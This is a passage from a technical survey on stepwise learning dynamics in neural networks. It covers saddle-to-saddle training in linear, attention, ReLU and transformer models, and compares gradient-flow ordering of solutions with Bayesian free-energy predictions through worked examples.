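2. Hold the residual fixed. Turn each dormant unit uphill on its utility and accumulate S until one unit reaches its threshold.
3. Make that unit active, and run gradient flow on all active units until they stop moving.
4. Compute the new residual and go back to step 2. Stop when no dormant units remain or the network has reached a local minimum.

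As in diagonal networks, the dormant units keep their progress from one round to the next.

An active unit can become dormant again if the refit in step 3 brings its weights back near zero. When σ is a pure power or a ReLU, gradient flow conserves (κ − 1)‖a‖² − ‖w‖². If this quantity starts far from zero, the unit can never come close to the origin. Small initial weights make the quantity close to zero, so the unit can return. A coefficient in a diagonal network switches off in this way.

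### Where gradient flow provably follows the cycle

For diagonal networks, the procedure reproduces the path of gradient flow as the starting scale α goes to zero. Kunin and colleagues proved this by relating the accumulated utility to the integral sᵢ in Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm. On the rescaled clock, the accumulated utility equals log cosh(2ηsᵢ)/(2η), where η is log(1/α) up to a constant. This approaches |sᵢ| as η grows. The convergence is slow. At α = 0.01, the procedure's first activation comes about 8% later than in the limit, and at α = 10⁻⁶ it still comes about 3% later.

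No general proof exists. Kunin and colleagues cite a theorem by Yuri Bakhtin, which shows that a system started at a critical point jumps from one critical point to another in the limit of vanishing random noise. This makes a similar limit plausible here, but in Bakhtin's setting noise keeps pushing the system away from each saddle, whereas here the only randomness is in the starting weights.

Newer theorems cover particular cases. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) studies a model whose units each multiply ν weight vectors together. For Gaussian starting weights of scale α, it proves that gradient flow approaches a greedy matching of units to parts of the target when time is rescaled by α^(ν − 2). The jump-time rule gives the same scaling for κ = ν. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves convergence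 to a similar sequence of jumps for ReLU networks on orthogonal inputs.

### Linear networks with unequal inputs

Kunin and colleagues analyze a fully connected linear network by splitting the matrix it computes into perpendicular rank-one pieces. They don't use individual hidden units as the pieces, because one can mix those units without changing the matrix. As in greedy low-rank learning, a dormant piece aligns with a singular direction of the part of the output-input covariance matrix Σᵧₓ that the network has not yet learned, and the corresponding singular value sets the piece's growth rate.

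Their Conjecture 4.1 describes the whole training path, even for inputs that aren't white. As α goes to zero, the network should learn one rank at a time, and its solution on each plateau should be the best linear predictor of that rank. The conjecture also predicts when the jumps between plateaus occur. In simulations with Gaussian inputs of very unequal variances, these predictions closely matched the growth of the network's singular values.

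The conjecture is hard to prove because the singular directions of the unexplained part can change after each refit, so a dormant piece may no longer be aligned with them. Kunin and colleagues argue that this problem disappears, and the conjecture holds, when Σₓₓ commutes with ΣᵧₓᵀΣᵧₓ. A mode with singular value σ then activates at rescaled time 1/σ, as with white inputs.

Even that case needs another condition. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1, and the targets are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂. Both matrices are diagonal, so they commute. The training equations give:

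| Piece | Growth rate | Rescaled jump time | Loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = x₁ | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| y₂ = 3x₂ | 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 |

Starting from tiny random weights, a network with at least two hidden units learns the first piece before the second and pauses at a loss of 4.5. The best rank-one predictor would fit the second piece and have a loss of 2. The conjecture as written therefore fails here. It needs the assumption that the pieces that grow fastest also lower the loss most.

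This assumption always holds for white inputs. When the input variances are unequal, the growth rate also depends on the scale of the input, because it is a covariance. The dynamical and Bayesian accounts then give different predictions, even for a linear network. Among rank-one solutions, the posterior would favour the one with loss 2 given enough data, but gradient flow visits the one with loss 4.5.

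### Attention heads pick up principal components

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. Kunin and colleagues apply their procedure to a simplified linear version that learns regression in context. Each training sequence contains N pairs (xₙ, yₙ) generated by a new random linear rule, followed by an input x whose y the model must predict. An attention head of rank one has two vectors, K and Q, and a number V, and it contributes

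V · Σₙ yₙ (K·xₙ)(Q·x)

to the prediction. Three factors multiply each other, so each head acts like a unit with κ = 3. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the initial utility is N·V·QᵀΣ²K. It is largest when K and Q both lie along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Once a head has fitted that component, it drops out of the utility, and the remaining heads turn towards the next.

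A component with variance λ ends up with the coefficient 1/(T + (N + 1)λ), where T is the sum of the variances of all components. Its activation lowers the loss by ½Nλ²/(T + (N + 1)λ). With 99 examples per sequence and variances 3, 2 and 1, the plateaus are:

| Active heads | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.12 |

The final loss is above zero because the sum over 99 examples fluctuates from one sequence to the next, and these heads cannot correct for that.

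The maximum utility is proportional to λ², so the network learns the components with the largest variance first. Kunin and colleagues give only a lower bound on each wait, √3/(Nμλ²), where μ is the length of the largest dormant head at the start of the plateau. The bound assumes that heads align instantly, which is not true for κ = 3. When they simulated the procedure without this assumption, it closely matched gradient flow.

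### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. With p = 20 positions, 15 + 8 gives 3. Researchers often study this task because trained networks solve it with waves, which makes the learned solution unusually easy to interpret.

Kunin and colleagues represent each number by rotating a fixed list of p values, the template. The network receives the template rotated by a places and again by b places, and has to produce it rotated by a + b places. Each unit has three weight vectors u, v and w, and it outputs

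(u·xₐ + v·x_b)² w

where xₐ and x_b are the two rotated templates. Expanding the square gives the product 2(u·xₐ)(v·x_b). If u and v are cosine waves of the same frequency, this product of cosines contains a cosine that depends on a + b, which is what the task requires.

Any template is a sum of cosine waves. Let M be the Fourier magnitude of one of these waves, which for most frequencies is p/2 times its amplitude. At that wave's frequency, a unit of length one can have a utility of at most √(2/(27p³))·M³. A unit with the highest overall utility therefore has three weight vectors that are all cosines of the template's strongest frequency.

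Kunin and colleagues also state that the utility has no other local maximum, but this cannot be right for κ = 3. Suppose a unit carries only a weaker frequency. Shifting a small part δ of its weights to the stronger one lowers the utility by an amount of order δ² and raises it by only order δ³. A unit can therefore settle on a weaker frequency if its random initial weights favour it. Such a unit takes longer to activate, so the network still learns frequencies in decreasing order of magnitude if the differences between those magnitudes outweigh the differences between the units' starting sizes.

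In the run that Kunin and colleagues report, p is 20, the network has 18 units, and the template contains frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with magnitudes 10, 5 and 2.5. Each unlearned frequency adds M²/p to the loss. The initial loss is thus 100/20 + 25/20 + 6.25/20 = 6.5625, and the later plateaus follow by removing one term at a time:

| Frequencies learned | Loss | Next magnitude | Its highest utility |
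|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5625 | 10 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.5625 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3125 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | – | – |

Halving the magnitude divides the drop by four and the highest utility by eight. If the largest dormant unit had length 0.01 at the start of every plateau, the three waits would last at least 11, 88 and 700 units of time. Gradient descent learned the frequencies in this order, and the alternating procedure closely tracked it when started from the same weights.

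The plateau losses also depend on the assumption that a group of at least six units activates together for each frequency. Squaring also produces terms that depend on a or b alone, and several units with different phases are needed to cancel them. A single unit can remove at most a ninth of a frequency's share of the loss, so activating one unit for frequency 1 would lower the loss only from 6.56 to about 6.01. The original procedure activates one unit per round, and Kunin and colleagues introduced the group as a simplification. But they proved that units aligned with a frequency stay aligned during refitting.

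In this task, the frequency that grows fastest also removes the most loss and needs no more units than the others. The run therefore supports the dynamical explanation but is not evidence against a Bayesian one.

The order in which frequencies are learned depends on their magnitudes in the template. In a one-hot code, which has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, all nonzero frequencies have the same magnitude, so this order disappears. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, analyse this code with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. They fix the size of each unit's weights and train only the directions. Each unit then almost surely ends with a single frequency, the one its random initial weights favour, and across many units all frequencies are equally common. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular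 Addition* (2026) describes the same competition among frequencies as a lottery ticket mechanism. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses the prior question of why training finds waves at all, and derives the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data.

### Other groups and activations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The rotations and reflections of a triangle form another, in which the order of the operations matters. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any finite group and to sequences of k operations, using units whose activation is a polynomial of degree k. It replaces frequencies with irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the group's operations. In a group where order matters, some of these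 representations need matrices larger than 1 × 1.

On each plateau, the units' utility is highest for the unlearned representation with the largest score

M^(k + 1) / (Cn)^((k − 1)/2)

Here M is the representation's strength in the code for the operations, n is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 otherwise. For the triangle with a one-hot code, both nontrivial representations are real and have strength 1. One has n = 1, records only whether the triangle has been flipped, and scores 1 for every k. The other has n = 2 and scores 0.71 for k = 2, 0.5 for k = 3 and 0.25 for k = 5.

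In the experiments, networks learned the flip first, and the gap between the two steps widened as k grew from 2 to 5. Marchetti and colleagues also raised the starting scale with k, at least after the first increase by a large factor, so the gaps are not strictly comparable.

The network learns the flip before the larger representation, even though the flip reduces the loss by only 1/12, compared with 1/3. But the flip is simpler. For k = 2, the paper's construction uses 12 units for the flip and 96 for the larger representation. A preference for good fit alone would reverse the observed order, but a trade-off between fit and complexity could produce it when data are scarce.

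The theory assumes that newly active units stay aligned with one representation while they refit. Marchetti and colleagues proved this only for the part of a unit's output that multiplies all k inputs together. In simulations, units stayed more closely aligned when the starting weights were smaller.

They also tested standard activations on modular addition. ReLU networks learned in a similar order to polynomial ones, as did tanh networks for k = 3 and networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for k = 2. With tanh for k = 2 and GeLU for k = 3, the networks learned several frequencies at roughly the same time. Expanded around zero, tanh has no quadratic term and GeLU has no cubic term, so both cases lack the term that drives the predicted growth.

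### Deeper networks

Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation of their procedure is that it covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks with smooth activations, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They gave the first r layers weights of scale ε and the other layers weights of ordinary size. As ε shrinks, the length of the plateau stays bounded for r = 1. For larger r, it grows as in a linear network with r layers, which matches the jump-time rule with r in place of κ. Adding layers with weights of ordinary size changes only the constants.

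With a single output, this first escape does not separate the features of the target. Near zero, a smooth activation is almost linear, so the early gradient depends on the target only through E[yx], the average product of output and input. Suppose y = tanh(x₁) + ½tanh(x₂), with independent Gaussian inputs of unit variance. This average points along (1, ½), so the network starts to learn both features at once, in that ratio.

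Rawal and DeWeese analyse only the first escape, so their result does not establish whether later steps separate the features. The result also requires E[yx] to be nonzero, so it does not apply to modular addition with a centred template, where neither input alone correlates with the answer.

For longer sequences, depth can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. The width of a two-layer network must grow exponentially with k, while a recurrent network processes one operation after another and can reuse the same units at every step. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such a recurrent solution by hand. When they trained recurrent networks on pairs of modular additions, the networks also learned one representation at a time, but no theory yet predicts the order.

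## Which architectures learn in steps, and when the steps disappear

A network learns in steps only if one piece of the solution grows much larger than the others while all of them are still tiny. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In linear units, the data make the weights grow faster in some directions than in others. In quadratic units, one unit grows faster than the rest because it started with larger weights. The two mechanisms can produce similar loss curves, but the curves respond differently to changes in the network and the data.

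### Fast directions and fast units

A linear unit's response is a weighted sum of its inputs. While its weights are near zero, their component along a mode with singular value s grows like e^(st), at the same rate in every unit. The mode with the largest s therefore outgrows the others in all units at once, and their weight vectors become nearly proportional.

A quadratic unit's response contains products of two input weights. Examples are a unit that squares a weighted sum and a head of linear attention, whose key and query weights multiply each other. The simplest equation with this kind of growth is

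dv/dt = v²

with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). As with the κ = 3 units of the previous section, a small lead widens. Suppose two units start at 0.0011 and 0.001. The first reaches 1 at time 908, when the second is only at 0.011. A lead of 10% has become a factor of about 90.

If both units start a thousand times smaller, the second has again grown only about elevenfold, to 0.000011, when the first reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues derive the same behaviour for networks of quadratic units with one output. In linear networks, the separation is weaker because the second mode grows from ε to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) by the time the first reaches 1.

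The two mechanisms also differ in how the network stores what it learns. A fast-growing direction is spread over all units, while a fast-growing unit holds its piece of the solution alone. Networks with fast-growing units are easier to prune because the weights of most units stay near zero.

### Changing the width, the data and the starting weights

Adding units to a linear network should hardly matter once there are enough for all the modes, because every unit follows the same growth rates. Adding quadratic units should shorten the plateaus, because drawing more starting values from the same distribution tends to make the largest one larger and the second largest closer to it.

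Among 10 values drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.001, the two largest are typically about 0.0015 and 0.0010. Among 100, they are about 0.0025 and 0.0021. Under dv/dt = v², units starting at these values take off at times of about 650 and 1,000 when there are 10 units, and 400 and 470 when there are 100. As predicted, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that extra heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, while extra width barely changed the loss curves of linear networks.

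Both models were then given three singular values. As these values became more equal, the plateaus shortened in both models. When all three were equal, only linear attention kept its later plateaus, because its heads still started at different sizes.

The prediction for linear networks also held roughly on real images, in two-layer networks of 1,000 units trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. For 0 and 1, the singular values that govern the first and second plateaus are 4.20 and 3.90. For 3 and 5, which are harder to distinguish, they are 4.62 and 1.38, and the second plateau was longer. ReLU networks showed the same pattern.

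Networks can learn in steps even from large starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, as the network found the best solution of its starting rank. It then plateaued and dropped as usual as the perturbation grew into new modes. Stepwise learning therefore depends on the network starting close to an invariant manifold of low effective width, where it behaves like a narrower network.

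If the initial low-rank weights already have as many modes as the target, the loss falls exponentially, and the network ends with low-rank weights that reflect the target. Many researchers treat an exponential loss curve as a sign of lazy learning, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a kernel model, but the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to tell which kind of learning took place.

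Steps also disappear when one unit is enough for the whole task. A linear network with a single output, for example, can compute only maps of rank at most one, so it encounters no further saddles after escaping the one at zero.

### Why tanh networks lose the pattern

Near zero, tanh(z) is almost z, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one and the weight vectors of its units line up. Their lengths still differ, because growth along the strongest mode multiplies them all by the same factor.

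In a linear network, units whose weight vectors point in the same direction but differ in length act as a single unit, because a unit with weights 2w responds exactly twice as strongly as one with weights w. This isn't true in a tanh network, where doubling the input from 1 to 2 only raises the output from 0.76 to 0.96. The units also turn in different directions as they grow, because the gradient depends on the slope of tanh at each data point, which is different for short and long weight vectors.

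The first escape leads a tanh network to rank-one weights, but nothing guides it from there towards a saddle with one effective unit. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the loss dropped abruptly once, and their theory did not predict what followed. When they replaced tanh(z) with z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero, the steps returned. With this activation, one unit grows while the others stay near zero. This keeps the network close to an invariant manifold, because a unit whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every input.

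Tanh networks can still learn in steps on particular tasks, as they did in Saxe and colleagues' experiment with nested categories, but the theory gives no general reason to expect it.

### ReLU networks on orthogonal data

A ReLU unit is linear on the data points that activate it, but different units start active on different points. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* analyzes the consequences when the inputs are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The layers start balanced, meaning each unit's output weight has the same magnitude as its input weight vector.

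During a plateau, a dormant unit turns towards a weighted sum of the data points that activate it, have labels of the same sign as its output weight, and are not yet fitted. With n training points, the logarithm of its size grows at the rate (1/n)√(Σy²), where the sum runs over these points. The first unit to reach order-one size then fits all its points exactly and does not change again.

For example, take four points with label 1 and two units with positive output weights. Unit A starts active on points 1, 2 and 3, and unit B on points 3 and 4. Their growth rates are √3/4 and √2/4, so A activates first, at time 2.3 on the clock that measures time in units of log(1/α). Only point 4 is now left for B, whose rate falls to 1/4. It activates at time 3.0:

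| Rescaled time | Active units | Points fitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.3 | none | none | 0.5 |
| 2.3 to 3.0 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125 |
| after 3.0 | A and B | all | 0 |

The theorem shows that gradient flow converges to such a sequence of jumps as the starting scale goes to zero. The network needs only about log n units to fit all n points with high probability. A given unit has the right sign and starts active on a given point with probability 1/4, so with 30 units and 64 points, the chance that at least one point lacks such a unit is about 1%.

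The network gains one unit at a time, but it doesn't always reach the best solution for that number of units before adding another. A single unit active on all four points could fit them with zero loss, yet training pauses at a one-unit solution with loss 0.125 and ends with two units. Comparing the best solutions of each width would not reveal this pause.

The final network still has fairly small weights. In the example, the sum of its squared weights is about 5.5, compared with 4 for the one-unit solution. In general, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* proves that this sum grows like √n and stays within a constant factor of the smallest possible value. For instance, if every label is 1 and each new unit fits half of the remaining points, the factor is about 2.4.

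### Deep networks

For deep ReLU networks, the theory mostly covers the first escape, when the weights leave the saddle at the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that along the fastest straight path out of the origin, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least of order ℓ^(1/4) times any other. Deeper layers are thus closer to rank one. They are also closer to linear, because their activations are mostly positive and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

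The bound grows slowly with depth, and ignoring constants, the factor is 2 at layer 16 and 10 at layer 10,000. With the constants included, if the fastest escape speed is half of a simple upper limit based on the size of the data and the initial gradient, the bound becomes informative only after about 450 layers. It therefore describes a tendency in very deep networks and constrains networks of ordinary depth very little.

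The early layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues give a small data set for which the fastest escape has a first layer of rank two, followed by layers of rank one, whereas in deep linear networks every layer has rank one at this point. They therefore propose measuring complexity by the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions one can pass the data through while still computing the same function. They conjecture that training raises the bottleneck rank step by step, but they prove nothing about later saddles. Their theorem also concerns the fastest escape direction, and a random start might lead to a slower one.

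*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* studies later saddles where some hidden units' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. It proves that a network starting very close to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small and settle into a direction, much as they do near the origin. In experiments, the network then escaped to another saddle of the same kind, and the weights of most of these units stayed small. The proof doesn't cover the move between saddles.

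A training method based on this pattern starts with one unit per layer and trains until the loss stops falling. It then adds a unit, with its position and weights carefully chosen, and trains again. This is a nonlinear analogue of the greedy low-rank procedure for matrices.

Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, change the speed of the steps. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer networks with no skip connections to ones whose connections bypassed one or two layers. All of them learned in steps, and those that bypassed more layers learned faster. The bypassed layers can stay near zero while the others learn, so the network escapes a saddle like a shallower network would. Transformers have skip connections throughout, and nobody has established which of their layers would gain units at each step.

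### When training stops at a simple solution

In a linear network with a known target, gradient flow can escape every plateau where the loss is above its minimum, but this isn't guaranteed in ReLU networks. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes a case in which training ends at a simple solution even though the network could fit every data point.

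The data follow a linear rule plus random noise. While the weights are still tiny, units with positive output weights turn towards one direction, and units with negative output weights turn towards the opposite one. Units with the same output sign then respond to the same half of the data and act like a single unit. The network can no longer fit the noise, because it has no units left that respond to only a small group of points.

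Training provably ends at a local minimum where the network computes the least-squares fit on each half of the data. This holds for any number of hidden units, so extra width doesn't help the network fit the noise. The proof assumes special starting weights and inputs that stay away from the boundary between the two halves, and it requires on the order of d³ log d samples for d input dimensions.

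Experiments without these special assumptions gave similar results. With five input dimensions, networks fitted the training data perfectly, including the noise, until there were about 3,000 samples. With ten dimensions, the threshold was near 25,000. Above the threshold, a few units still failed to align and fitted a handful of noisy points, which made the networks' test error slightly higher than that of least squares.

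More data therefore led to a simpler final network here, whereas in the earlier Bayesian example with solutions A and B, it favoured the more complex solution. The results differ because B's extra complexity captured real structure, while extra complexity here would capture only noise.

### Accuracy can change while the loss is flat

A classifier's accuracy can change a lot while its loss stays nearly flat. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that networks trained from very small weights can quickly become accurate, lose much of that accuracy, and recover it much later. The early rise happens before the loss visibly changes, and accuracy is lowest around the time the loss starts to fall. They saw this in deep linear networks, in ReLU networks on handwritten digits, and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images.

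Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so even tiny scores can give the right answer. At first, training adds a small multiple of the whole target signal to the random starting output, which helps every class. Then the fastest modes dominate the output and mask the distinctions that the weaker modes carry, so accuracy falls. It recovers as the network learns the weaker modes.

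Suppose a two-layer linear network is trained on three classes, where each example contains only the feature of its own class and the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1. With H hidden units, the correct score for an example of the third class soon becomes about √H times as large as the wrong scores, and then grows like e^(2t). But the first class's score for the same example grows faster, like e^(4t), because it combines growth along the first and third modes.

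That wrong score starts with a random sign. If it is positive, it overtakes the correct score at about t = ¼ log H. For H = 10,000 and starting weights of scale 10⁻⁸, the network would get this example right from about t = 0.01, get it wrong from about t = 2.3, and reach its first large drop in loss only at about t = 4.8. Smaller starting weights would delay the drop in loss but not the earlier changes in the network's answer.

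Accuracy doesn't fall and recover in every network. Gusev and colleagues proved that a single-layer linear model whose final classifier makes no training errors never loses accuracy during training, if the input features are uncorrelated and equally large. A two-layer network that learned a permutation, which sends each input to a different output, also kept its early accuracy. All modes of a permutation have the same strength, so the data doesn't make any mode grow faster than the others. With three layers, a mode's small initial lead grows by itself, and accuracy did fall and recover.

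These results limit what "simple first" can mean. The early accurate classifier uses many tiny modes at once. Complexity rises step by step if we count only the modes that have grown large enough to affect the loss, but not otherwise.

### How far this reaches transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a stepwise result for a simplified transformer in which the attention matrices are diagonal and only they are trained. With starting weights of size α, each stage lasts a time proportional to log(1/α) and activates at most one new diagonal entry. Unlike the theorems for diagonal linear networks, this one allows softmax attention and other smooth nonlinearities, but it assumes that each stage ends at a stable resting point for the active weights. Cross-entropy loss can violate this assumption by pushing weights towards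 infinity.

They also trained ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2 with cross-entropy and Adam. They measured the change in the weights since the start of training, because random starting weights already have high rank. The stable rank of this change (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared one) rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. For image models on CIFAR-10, the pattern was visible at the usual starting scale and clearer at smaller ones.

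This is good evidence that transformers add directions gradually, but stable rank cannot show whether the directions arrive one at a time. Effective rank has the same limitation in the self-supervised experiments. The published curves also average stable rank over the heads in a layer.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) reports that in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the rank of the attention matrices dropped sharply while the loss was on a plateau. This may be compatible with the measurements that show the rank rising. A small random matrix has many singular values of similar size, so when one direction outgrows the rest, the effective rank of the whole matrix falls even though training has added a direction. The rank of the change in the weights since initialization can still rise later, as more directions grow.

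*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies saddle-to-saddle dynamics in multi-head softmax attention, using a controlled task where some past positions matter more than others. It trains the value and attention weights together, because freezing some of them to force separate stages would hide how the heads interact.

Language model pre-training usually shows no staircase in the overall loss. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to two billion parameters and tracked the relative sizes of the singular values in each weight matrix. In the smallest model, these relative sizes changed quickly during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to 4. After that they hardly changed, even though the weights kept moving and the loss kept falling slowly. This suggests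 that later learning did not consist mainly of singular values emerging one after another, since that would have kept changing their relative sizes noticeably.

A network can learn components in order even when its loss curve is smooth, as linear networks with closely packed singular values do. Language models may learn many small pieces in overlapping steps, which the overall loss would average out. Detecting such steps would require tracking individual abilities or directions during training.

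## How the Bayesian free energy orders the same solutions

Two-layer linear networks, which statisticians call reduced-rank regression, allow the closest comparison between the two explanations because their learning coefficients are known exactly. The free energy ranks the low-rank solutions on the training path by their probability after n samples.

### The price of each rank

Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated λ and m for these networks in 2005. Both numbers depend on the target only through its rank r. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the formula case by case. In the main case, with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, it is

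λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8

If M + N + H + r is odd, λ is larger by 1/8, and m is 2 instead of 1. The main case requires that M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N. For 4 × 4 matrices and four hidden units, the formula gives:

| Rank of the target | Part of λ from the modes present | Part from keeping the rest at zero | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
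| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The set of 4 × 4 matrices of rank r has dimension r(8 − r), and the second column is half of that. The third column is easiest to understand for the zero matrix, where the second layer has to map every output of the first to zero. In the largest family of such weights, the first layer has rank two. This family has 20 dimensions, out of 32 in weight space. The other 12 directions change what the network computes, and each adds ½ to λ. For a full-rank target there are 16 such directions, so λ is 8.

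The first mode thus raises λ by 1, and the second and third raise it by 0.5 each. The fourth leaves λ unchanged and adds only a penalty of order log log n.

Different weights that compute the same matrix can have different local values of λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that λ is smallest where the layers and their products have the lowest possible ranks. The saddles that training approaches from small weights have this property because their unused directions are zero in both layers. Among all the weights that compute a given low-rank matrix, training therefore passes near those with the smallest λ, calculated as though that matrix were the target.

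The increase in λ from learning a mode also depends on the width of the network. With six hidden units instead of four, λ is 7.5 for rank zero and 8 for every other rank. With eight or more, it is 8 for every rank. The second layer is then large enough to cancel the output of any first layer, and doing so takes 16 conditions, as many as fitting a full-rank matrix. At these widths, a higher rank adds nothing to the free energy at order log n, so the formula predicts no Bayesian steps. Gradient flow from small weights still learns in steps, and extra width hardly changes them.

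Depth lowers λ at low ranks. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives a formula for λ in linear networks with any number of layers. For ranks 0 to 4, networks with three 4 × 4 weight matrices have λ = 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8 and 8, and those with four or more have λ = 5, 6.5, 7.5, 8 and 8. With four or more matrices, λ therefore rises by 1.5 from rank zero to rank one, compared with 1 in two-layer networks. Adding biases, which are constants added to each unit's output, raises λ by half the number of outputs at every rank, so the differences between ranks stay the same.

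Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, recalculated these values for a special case of reduced-rank regression by a different method and got the same answer. Lau and colleagues estimated λ by random sampling in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values.

### How many samples a mode needs

Suppose the inputs are white and the outputs have Gaussian noise of unit variance. Adding a mode of strength s to the network's solution lowers the loss by s²/2, and so lowers the first term of the free energy by ns²/2. It also raises the complexity term by Δλ log n, where Δλ is the increase in λ. The two effects balance at the critical sample size, which satisfies

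ns²/2 = Δλ log n

For a first mode with s = 0.1 and Δλ = 1, this becomes n = 200 log n, which gives about 1,460 samples. A second mode with s = 0.05 and Δλ = 0.5 gives about 3,230. The formula therefore favours the zero solution below 1,460 samples, the rank-one solution between 1,460 and 3,230, and the rank-two solution above 3,230.

All solutions of the same rank have the same λ, so the one that fits the strongest modes has the lowest free energy. The posterior therefore adds strong modes before weak ones, as gradient flow does with white inputs.

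The order of the solutions is more reliable than the critical sample sizes. Rank one has m = 2, while ranks zero and two have m = 1, so the log log n term favours rank one. Including this term moves the critical sizes from 1,460 and 3,230 to about 990 and 5,130. At these sizes log log n is only about 2, so the bounded terms that the formula leaves out could easily matter as much.

### Two inputs that come in opposite orders

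The agreement can fail when the inputs have different variances, as in the fully connected network that learned y₁ = x₁ before y₂ = 3x₂. The same can happen in a diagonal network, whose coefficients are products uv. Suppose that

y = 0.5A + 1.5B

where A and B are independent inputs with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. For independent inputs, gradient flow from vanishing weights activates a coefficient at a rescaled time of one divided by its input's covariance with y. The covariance is 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A activates first, at time 0.5, and B follows at time 0.67.

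But B improves the fit more. Using B alone lowers the loss by ½ · 1.5² · 1 = 1.125, whereas using A alone lowers it by ½ · 0.5² · 4 = 0.5. The two solutions have the same λ and m, so the terms containing them cancel in the comparison. With unit noise, the free energy of the B solution is lower by 0.625n, apart from bounded terms. The posterior therefore puts more weight on the B solution, but training pauses at the solution that uses only A.

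For independent inputs, gradient flow activates coefficients in decreasing order of |b|v, where b is the true coefficient and v is the variance of the input. Activating a coefficient improves the fit by an amount proportional to b²v. The two quantities give the same order when all the variances are equal, but otherwise an input with a large variance can activate before one that explains more of y.

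How soon the posterior adds each input depends on whether one compares solutions within one diagonal network or treats networks with and without the input as separate models. For a single coefficient uv, λ is ½ whether the true value is zero or not, but m is 2 at zero, where the optimal weights form a cross, and 1 at any other value, where they form smooth curves. Within one network, an extra nonzero coefficient therefore raises the free energy by log log n. Between separate models, it raises the free energy by ½ log n, because the model without the input has no weights to fit for it.

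With unit noise, A and B are so informative that the first few samples would justify including both. A noise variance of 1,000 divides both gains by 1,000 and spreads the thresholds out. Within one network, the formula then gives thresholds of about 1,790 samples for B and 4,250 for A. With separate models, B still comes first, at about 3,640 samples, and A follows at about 9,120.

The free energy penalty for a new coefficient also depends on how the coefficients are parametrized. For the form u²/4, which Berthier studied, λ is ¼ at zero and ½ elsewhere, so each new coefficient adds ¼ log n to the free energy. Gradient flow can activate coefficients one at a time in both kinds of network.

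### Why units matter to gradient flow

Changing the units of A can reverse the training order. If we measure A in units twice as large, its variance becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 1. A still explains the same part of y, but its covariance with y is halved:

| Input | Variance | Coefficient | Covariance with y | Activation time | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original units | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
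| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.125 |
| A, larger units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

In the new units gradient flow activates B first, in agreement with the free energy.

A gradient is a change in loss per unit of distance in weight space, so it depends on how we measure distance. Doubling the coefficient of A is equivalent to multiplying both of its weights by √2. If we train the original network and then express its path in the new weights, these weights move twice as fast as they would if we had trained them directly. A therefore activates at time 0.5 in the first case and at time 1 in the second.

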